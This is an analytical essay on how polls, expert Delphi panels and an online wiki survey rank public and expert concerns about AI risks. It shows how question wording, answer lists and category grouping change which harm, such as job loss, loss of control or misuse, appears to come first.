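AP-NORC's question had the opposite weakness, since respondents could call every aim important. As a result, human control and protecting workers were nearly tied, with about 8 in 10 respondents calling each important. Fortune reports that most people also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

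An official could reasonably conclude from these ratings that the public cares more about workers than about beating China, because the gap is around 30 points. But only three of the six aims are protections against a harm, and fraud and fake videos are not among them, so neither could have come first.

People may rank their concerns in an order that the ratings don't record. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that losing jobs, including his own, was his "No. 1 concern" with AI. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control where the technology was going. Someone like him could rate both aims "extremely important", and his ratings would not show that job losses concerned him most.

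A forced choice can break a tie between two risks. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a survey that asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. This doesn't fully resolve the tie in AP-NORC's poll, because economic disruption includes more than lost jobs, and people can worry most about the economy while wanting the government to deal with control first.

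### Reasons in people's own words

These two harms rank in yet another order when people answer in their own words. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. In half of the sample, Pew then asked those who had given one of these ratings for their main reason. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the categories into which coders sorted the answers from these 1,515 people.

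| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share | Largest answers within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Eroded human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence on AI, thinking less or laziness (22%) |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real (11%) |
| Loss of human control | 17% | AI taking over (9%), no control over AI (8%) |
| Scams, hacking and other malicious use | 11% | |
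| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven (6%) |

Job loss tied for fifth place, at 9%. People who rated the risks as medium or low did not get this question, so the 9% amounts to about 5% of all adults. Of those who got the question, 16% left it blank.

The order depends partly on how Pew grouped the answers. Pew combined several kinds of answer into one category about control and another about human abilities, but counted job loss on its own. Without the grouping, dependence on AI would still come first with 22%, but malicious use would rise from fourth to tie for second with the difficulty of telling what is real. Job loss would tie with AI taking over, at 9% each.

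Some of the answers could also fit more than one category. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the concern about control with a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about slow lawmaking, which is rather different from worrying about a machine that nobody can switch off. The report illustrates malicious use with a man who feared that criminals would fake people's faces and voices, which is also a worry about telling what is real. Coders could give an answer several codes, so such answers may count twice.

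Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. Before the open question, respondents said how important it was to be able to spot AI-made content, whether they wanted more control over AI in their own lives, and how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Those subjects closely match the three most common reasons. None of the earlier published questions was about jobs or crime.

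This suggests an order effect but doesn't prove one. Pew may have chosen those subjects because it already knew people cared about them, and wanting a say over the AI in one's own life differs from fearing that AI will take over. A split-ballot test in which half the respondents got the open question first would show how much the earlier questions affected the answers.

The survey, conducted in one week, allows one comparison between open and closed questions on nearly the same harm. In the closed question, 51% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about people losing the ability to do things on their own. In the open answers, 27% of those who rated AI's risks high, or about 15% of all adults, cited eroded abilities and connections. The 51% includes everyone who shares the concern, whereas the 15% includes only people who rated the risks high and gave this as a main reason.

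### Expecting fewer jobs

Closed questions make job loss look far more important than the 9% figure does. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Fewer jobs was the answer of 71%, up from 64% in August 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% expected fewer job opportunities.

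A newspaper could report that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, or that fewer than one in ten of those who see high risks name job loss as a reason. Both statements can be true because people can expect a harm without ranking it first. A retired person may expect fewer jobs but worry more about scams.

The year between the two surveys explains little of the gap, because 64% already expected fewer jobs ten months before the open question. Job loss may have changed rank in open answers over a longer period, though. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) says job loss was one of the top reasons for concern in 2021. A fall to joint fifth since then wouldn't necessarily mean that people worry less about work, because chatbots became widely available in between and gave people other problems to name.

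Job loss can also rank lower when a pollster adds an unexpected option. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job loss. Pew's open answers had no category for electricity, and only 2% mentioned harm to the environment. As with the list of job features in Schuman and Presser's experiment, people may choose a listed worry that they would not have raised themselves. But data centres were also in the news more by early 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

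The comparison between job loss and loss of control now has four results.

| Method | Jobs or the economy | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings (AP-NORC) | About 80% | About 80% |
| Choice of the greater worry (Foundation for American Innovation) | Ahead | Behind |
| Open answers, grouped (Pew) | 9% | 17% |
| Open answers, ungrouped (Pew) | 9% | 9% for AI taking over, 8% for no control over AI |

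A campaigner for either cause could cite a respectable survey in support. The first two rows differ in wording and sample as well as format, so they can't show how much the format mattered. The last two rows report the same set of responses and differ only in how the coders' categories were added up.

### AI on lists of everything people fear

Chapman's survey ranks dangers of all kinds, from corrupt officials to influenza, by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, took this to mean that AI frightens people more than a terminal diagnosis in the family.

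That conclusion rests on a tenth of a percentage point. Fear of AI harming the political process stood at 51.9%, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill at 51.8%. In a sample of 1,000, that would be one person. Fear of AI harming the economy, at 49.7%, ranked below both the fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill and the fear of a loved one dying. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, warned in the same article that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

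Comparing the list with the previous year's reveals a larger problem. The 2025 percentages come from *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025).

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% (1st) | 61.1% (1st) |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% (6th) | 58% (2nd) |
| AI harming the political process | Not on the list | 51.9% (3rd) |
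| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% (2nd) | 51.8% (4th) |
| AI harming the economy | Not on the list | 49.7% (7th) |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% (10th) | 48.9% (8th) |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% (outside top ten) | 48.2% (9th) |
| AI replacing people at work | 49.2% (outside top ten) | Below 47.3% (outside top ten) |

Many fears became less common in 2026, so an item needed a smaller share to reach the top ten. The tenth item had 52.7% in 2025 and 47.3% in 2026. AI harming the political process made the 2026 list with 51.9%, which would have been too low in 2025. Biological warfare entered the top ten even though the share of people who feared it fell by about four points. Ayhan quotes the survey's founder, Christopher Bader, suggesting that the "increase" in this fear may reflect a general sense of uncertainty, but only its rank rose.

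The two AI fears in the top ten were also new to the questionnaire. The only fear about AI on the 2025 list was that it would replace people at work. That fear rose from 46.8% in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) to 49.2% a year later. In 2026 it ranked between 20th and 25th, so its share must have been below the tenth item's 47.3%. If the wording stayed the same, this fear became less common in the year that AI reached the top ten. People may well have feared AI's effect on politics in 2025 too, but that year's survey didn't ask about it.

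Chapman measured fear, which may not match what people want the government to tackle first. A presenter on Marketplace nevertheless described the list as "really like a priority list" that shows where to start in making the world better.

AI ranked much lower in a British study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In the summer of 2024, the organisation asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the results. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes.

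First place again depended on how the researchers grouped the categories. Climate change led when they counted each category separately. When they combined related categories, 75% of people had named weapons of mass destruction or war in general, and 65% had named climate change or another environmental problem.

Rethink Priorities compared its results with a British poll from 2023, in which YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list.

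| Cause of extinction | Own words, 2024 | From a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% (1st) | 38% (2nd) |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% (2nd) | 55% (1st) |
| Pandemics | 37% (3rd) | 29% (3rd) |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% (4th) | 20% (4th) |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Apart from the top two, which swapped places, the causes came in the same order. The percentages for AI are further apart than they appear, because nearly everyone in the 2024 study gave three answers, while people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked about two. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of all answers in the 2024 study and 8% or 9% in the YouGov poll. The researchers suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but feel silly writing it down.

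Limiting people to three answers can also create differences between groups. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, which surprised the researchers because the party's manifesto hadn't mentioned it. They were also much less likely to name climate change, so more of them had an answer left for another risk. Having people rate each risk separately would show whether Reform UK supporters worry more about AI than other parties' supporters do.

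The 9% and Politico's 63% come from polls that differ in country, date and format, so they don't show that fear of extinction rose sevenfold in two years. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 15%, so even in 2024 many people who wouldn't have named AI unprompted may have thought the danger was real.

### Findings that survive a change of method

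When two firms' polls disagree, it is usually impossible to say why. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which Chapman's respondents could not have heard in the spring. Some firms poll all adults and others only registered voters. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling addresses, but only about 3% of the people it tries to recruit end up answering a given survey, and a firm that recruits differently will reach different people. Agreement is more informative, because if a result stays the same despite these differences, no single one is likely to have produced it.

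The view that AI is developing too fast passes this test easily.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls differed in their samples and answer options. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers registered voters, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. YouGov (2026) reports a higher figure, 71%, from a May poll, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents in another poll a few weeks later.

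It is less clear what people want done about the pace of AI development. Politico offered two options, and 48% of respondents wanted to pause development while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered. "Most Americans want AI to slow down" is therefore a safer summary than "half of Americans want a pause".

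The expectation of fewer jobs is also consistent across pollsters. About 70% of respondents in both Pew's and Quinnipiac's polls expected fewer jobs, as did a majority in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Democrats were consistently more concerned about AI's risks than Republicans, but the size of the gap varied. In YouGov's September poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. In Politico's poll, Harris voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

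Different pollsters find majority concern about catastrophe when people rate the danger by itself, as in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. When the results rank AI harms against each other, loss of control doesn't come first alone. It ranked below human misuse in Quinnipiac's forced choice and below economic disruption in the think tank's, tied with protecting workers in AP-NORC's ratings, and came third in Pew's open answers. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

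No harm consistently ranks first. Human misuse ranked first in Quinnipiac's forced choice, harm to politics among Chapman's AI fears, eroded abilities in Pew's open answers, and electricity costs in the poll that RealClearPolling described. The other three could not have ranked first at Quinnipiac because they were not among the two options its question offered. Harm to politics could not have ranked first at Pew either, even though people answered in their own words, because the coders had no category for it.

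## Expert panels that rank AI risks

Specialists have thought about AI risks more than most people who answer polls, so their rankings might depend less on how a researcher asks. A good test is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and his colleagues published in June 2026. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries.

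The researchers presented 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. In September 2025, experts rated the risks they said they knew about. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the panel's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

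To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The table shows two of these areas.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
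| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

An expert who gives 10% to minor harm, 40% to substantial, 30% to severe and 20% to catastrophic has an average severity of (0.1 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 3.6. The researchers averaged these scores across experts.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

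### One panel, several orders

In a separate question, experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations | Named in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside first five |
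| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less | Outside first five |

"Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. It ties for first by average severity, but at least six other risks have a higher chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which aren't in the table, came third and joint fourth among the experts' top concerns.

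"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity, the largest disagreement the researchers discuss. They suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have especially stood out, or that experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't fully capture.

The scale seems a poor fit for this risk, because the risk's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten areas of harm covers either. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern wrote that it "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse. The same expert left out some highly probable risks because governments and companies would probably deal with them soon. Another chose loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected". These experts were thinking about which risks need more attention, and that is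 closer to the last column of Dana's table than to severity.

The other explanation is harder to assess because the researchers changed both the question and the people answering it. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, but the other 161 could also name it as a top concern. If non-specialists worry about overreliance more than specialists do, the two rankings would differ even if each expert answered consistently. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check how often each group named overreliance. If the 111 specialists named it as often as the others did, the difference in who answered would not explain the gap.

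### How firm the ranks are

The first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05 points on the severity scale. A risk's average would rise by that much if every expert moved five percentage points from "substantial" to "severe". One participant noticed that people tend to adjust their estimates in round numbers, and asked how much bias there was in shifts "like 5-10%". The gap between first and fifth is therefore about as large as the smallest adjustment many experts would make.

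The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. A value of 17.5% lies within the intervals of all five risks. Among the top concerns, third and fifth place differ by half a percentage point, or one or two people.

Different people also rated different risks. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24. As many as 163 people were qualified to rate lack of transparency, but only 34 were qualified to rate environmental harm. Environmental harm was one of five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigations. The researchers acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. If the people who study environmental harm are more alarmed about it than transparency specialists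 are about transparency, the ranking partly reflects differences between the two groups of people.

The study's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for the public, lists it first among its "top takeaways". A footnote in the paper warns that small changes to the scale's definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, and that the line is only a reference level. But both the paper and the summary also argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, which gives the line more weight than the footnote does.

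The researchers changed one of those definitions after testing the questionnaire on six experts. They raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

Experts also seem to have understood the threshold differently. One wrote that "AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by five years and adding up ordinary frauds. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain even without any single disaster. An expert who pictured one enormous event would give a much lower probability. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm an AI system causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The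 rounds of comments revealed these ambiguities, which an ordinary poll would not have done, but didn't resolve them. The researchers applied their test for consensus only to other questions, about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The severity ranking averages the answers of experts who disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, on the team's website, sorts the risks by their "catastrophic" figures by default, but readers can sort by average severity instead. The site describes the "catastrophic" figures as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic, which is misleading because experts divided their points among the severity levels. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average probability, so it could be that high even if no expert thought catastrophe was likely.

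### Overlapping categories and AI welfare

Terrorists' use of AI to design a biological weapon would fit two of the top three categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. According to one appendix, the taxonomy's categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main text, these two overlap in practice.

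The overlap can push both categories to the top of the severity ratings, because experts may imagine the same attack when they rate each one. But when experts can name only three concerns, similar categories split the votes. If the researchers had merged these two, between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts would have named the combined category, depending on how many had picked both. Merging disinformation campaigns with the loss of a shared reality would have given between 22.1% and 43.7%, so either combined category could have come first.

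Overlap also makes it wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The researchers warn against this kind of inference because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Another of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten areas of harm included harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult. One expert thought there was almost certainly nothing to worry about, but that in the remote case that AI systems could suffer, their suffering might vastly exceed that of all factory farming. Another considered the harm to humans if people wrongly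 decided that AI systems mattered morally. Averaging these answers combines judgments about harm to AI systems with judgments about harm to humans.

The researchers sensibly left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings don't show that experts consider it unimportant. But the claim that "all 24 risks" have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes AI welfare.

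### How wording affects AI researchers

The Delphi study used one wording for each question, so it can't show how much another wording would have changed the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) varied the wording at random in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their forecasts are now dated, but the differences in answers between wordings are still good evidence about how experts answer.

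In some questions, respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half estimated the probability that this would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first version but 17 in the second. Someone with a settled forecast should give consistent answers to both, since "a 50% chance within 20 years" and "20 years until a 50% chance" mean the same thing.

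*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, had found such differences in all its prediction questions. Nobody knows which version of the questions is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, and the resulting date of 2047 partly reflects that choice.

A third version asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, and the date moved to 2116, almost 70 years later than for tasks. The gap is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks. But the versions also differed in other ways. Before answering, respondents to the occupation version considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't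 know which of these differences, if any, explains the gap.

Wording can affect whether opinion appears to change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared answers from 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecasts shifted significantly when the question gave years and asked for probabilities (p = 0.03), but showed no sign of a shift when it gave probabilities and asked for years (p = 0.86). With so few people, this difference could be chance, but it suggests that a trend found by repeating the same question might not appear with another wording.

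Grace and colleagues also gave random groups one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What causes the outcome | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents nevertheless gave loss of control the higher probability. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points, but even that is more than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had the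 same two medians. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine, as with the specific AI harms in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

Adding research on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research made no significant difference to how highly respondents thought society should prioritise the field. The effects on experts were far smaller than the gap between the public's percentage and "1 in X" estimates, although these researchers were not asked for "1 in X" estimates.

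Researchers sometimes leave out the question's wording when they report results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average prediction was 23%. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected it, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share and the probability can be very different, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

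### The researchers' greatest worry

Critics of the Grace survey object to its subject as well as its wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he argued took an "existential-risk perspective". About 15% of those invited took part. If other sceptics also declined, the sample would be more worried than the field as a whole.

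In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into 51 categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, answers that question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey's 3% figure doesn't support this answer, because respondents could name only one worry. In the Grace survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and many of them could still worry most about misuse.

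The number of categories also affects the ranking. "Alignment and control", which concerns keeping AI systems in line with human values, was a separate category with 4.0%. Combined with existential risk, it could reach 7%, about the same as jobs. But malicious use and misuse could together reach 20.5%, so regrouping the answers would not put loss of control first.

The order of harms was different when the same researchers chose from a list. Their three most common choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. When they answered in their own words, only 4.0% gave privacy as their greatest worry. Lists had a similar effect in the experiments on jobs and national problems, and the researchers' expertise didn't prevent it here.

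Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 Grace survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the questions also differed. Respondents in 2023 chose the speed that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and stopping wasn't an option.

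### Comparing experts with the public

O'Donovan and colleagues took their list of harms from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics so they could compare researchers' answers with the public's. Both groups had the same top three. In fourth place, the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less social interaction. The surveys were a year apart and the researchers came from many countries, though those based in Britain had similar views to the rest.

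The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Less than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

A well-known American comparison seems to suggest the opposite. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which draws on Pew surveys, concluded that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future". The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* mentions only two exceptions, elections and personal relationships, which both groups expect AI to harm. Pew's 2025 comparison, with 1,013 experts, asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on different parts of society. O'Donovan and colleagues note that it also found that both groups wanted more regulation.

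These findings are compatible because two groups can rank harms in the same order but disagree about how bad each one is. If the public scores disinformation, cybercrime and job loss at 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, and experts score them at 6, 5 and 4, the two groups disagree on every score but their rankings match. An agency needs the ranks to choose which harm to tackle first and the scores to decide how strictly to regulate AI.

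Asking everyone the same question makes such comparisons more reliable. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when AI would manage 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Differences in wording cannot explain that gap, although another wording might have changed the public's answer more than the experts'. The question was about timing, however, so the answers do not show which harms each group would rank first.

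No such comparison exists for the Delphi study's ranking, because the panel contained only experts. Differences between that ranking and the public polls mostly reflect which items each one listed. Power centralization was the experts' second most common concern, but neither Quinnipiac's choice between humans and AI agents nor AP-NORC's six aims for the government included it. Higher electricity costs came first in the poll that RealClearPolling described, but the experts' list had no item for household bills. Asking a random sample of the public to choose up to three of the same 24 risks would show how much of the difference remains. Many of the descriptions would need plainer language first, and testing the new wording on some of the experts would show whether it changed their answers.

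## An open online vote on AI risks

The Delphi researchers fixed their list of 24 risks before the first expert answered, and Quinnipiac gave the public only two options. An open question lets respondents give any answer, but researchers have to sort the answers into categories, and respondents never judge one another's ideas. A wiki survey combines the two approaches by having respondents choose between pairs of statements and letting them add their own, which later respondents then see.

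In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe the method and All Our Ideas, the free website they built for it. Organisers write one question and a set of seed statements, which are available when voting opens. A visitor sees a random pair of statements and picks one, or says that she can't decide. She then gets another pair, and can continue for as long as she likes. She can also submit a statement, which joins the pool once the organisers approve it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports more than 27,000 uses of the site since 2010.

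A statement's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that a randomly chosen respondent will pick it over another randomly chosen statement. If a statement has w wins and l losses, the website calculates the score as 100 × (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). A new statement therefore starts at 50, and a few early votes can't push it to 0 or 100.

Salganik and Levy point out that this formula counts votes instead of people, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. It also gives a statement as much credit for beating an unpopular statement as for beating a popular one. Their slower statistical model, which estimates how much each respondent values each statement, avoids both problems. In their two test surveys, the model and the formula gave very similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.95.

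The scores are relative. Someone who likes every statement still has to reject one from each pair, so a score of 67 doesn't mean that 67% of people support the statement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) notes that All Our Ideas can't measure that kind of support, unlike platforms where people agree or disagree with each statement.

### The 2023 vote

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a wiki survey on AI that the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, ran over two weeks in June 2023. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. The 1,000 American participants matched the census by age, gender, income and region. They voted on ways to complete the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ...". After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

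Participants had written all five of the highest-scoring statements. The table gives shortened versions of the top and bottom five.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems; over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern" | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls to check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
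| AI is used "to help (not hurt) people" | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for "subversive purposes", and the people with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| AI systems should be as free to speak as people are | 33 |
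| Get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" | 20 |

The organisers concluded that people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, wanted to avoid overreliance on technology they didn't understand, and worried about misuse. To compare governance with specific risks, the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, some for types of risk and others for ways of dealing with risk, and averaged the scores in each. The next table shows eight of the 15.

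| Category | Rank | Statements | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 1st | 5 | Dealing with risk |
| Understanding | 2nd | 5 | Dealing with risk |
| Governance | 3rd | 32 | Dealing with risk |
| Misuse | 4th | 19 | Risk |
| Advanced AI, including AI "taking over" | 6th | 10 | Risk |
| Social and economic effects, including jobs | 9th | 21 | Risk |
| Effects on thinking skills | 12th | 3 | Risk |
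| Non-interference (objections to heavy regulation) | 15th | 3 | Dealing with risk |

### Remedies compared with harms

The organisers deliberately included both harms and remedies to learn which risks people wanted to measure and reduce, and how. But a remedy has an advantage over a harm in a paired vote, because it can appeal to people with different fears. Suppose one person fears fraud most, another bias and a third job loss, and each ranks regulation second because it might help with that fear. Regulation then beats each harm by two votes to one and scores 67, although it is nobody's first choice. The result therefore doesn't establish that people care more about governance than about the harms it is meant to prevent.

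Among the categories of risk, misuse ranks first and advanced AI third. This is probably the fairest ranking of harms in the exercise, although it still depends on how the organisers sorted the statements. Social and economic effects rank sixth out of 11, which is surprisingly low given how many people in other surveys worry about jobs. But that category also covers inequality, the environment and economic growth, so jobs alone could score well above its average.

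The category sizes add up to 166, so some of the 136 statements must count more than once. The organisers found it significant that governance came third despite being the largest category. They were right that its average is hard to change. Replacing a statement that scores 67 with one that scores 47 lowers the average of 32 statements by 0.6 points, but lowers the average of five statements by four points. The top two categories have five statements each, so a single popular statement could have decided their places.

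The category for ways of dealing with risk also included the last-place entry, because the organisers put objections to heavy regulation in it. The results suggest that participants preferred more control of AI to less, which is a narrower finding than a preference for governance over risks. Even this finding is partly due to the prompt. Someone who dislikes regulation might still have rejected "Let it run wild" because it is an odd way to finish a sentence about making AI safe.

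Some of the other low scores may come from clumsy wording. The statement comparing AI with nuclear weapons calls for very strict regulation but came third from last, perhaps because, when read together with the prompt, it begins "I want to make sure AI models are dangerous". The statement about a model repeating what its user will agree with seems to be missing the word "not". If voters saw it as the report prints it, its score of 37 could mean that they disliked flattering chatbots, which is the opposite of what a reader of the ranking would assume.

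### Two ideas in the top statement

The winning statement combines a call for people to understand AI with a warning against relying on it too much, so a voter could have chosen it for either reason. Understanding seems to have been the more popular half, since that category ranked second while effects on thinking skills ranked twelfth. Emotional attachment to chatbots, which the Delphi study counted as a form of overreliance, was in the bottom five. These categories are small, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't support treating overreliance as the public's top concern.

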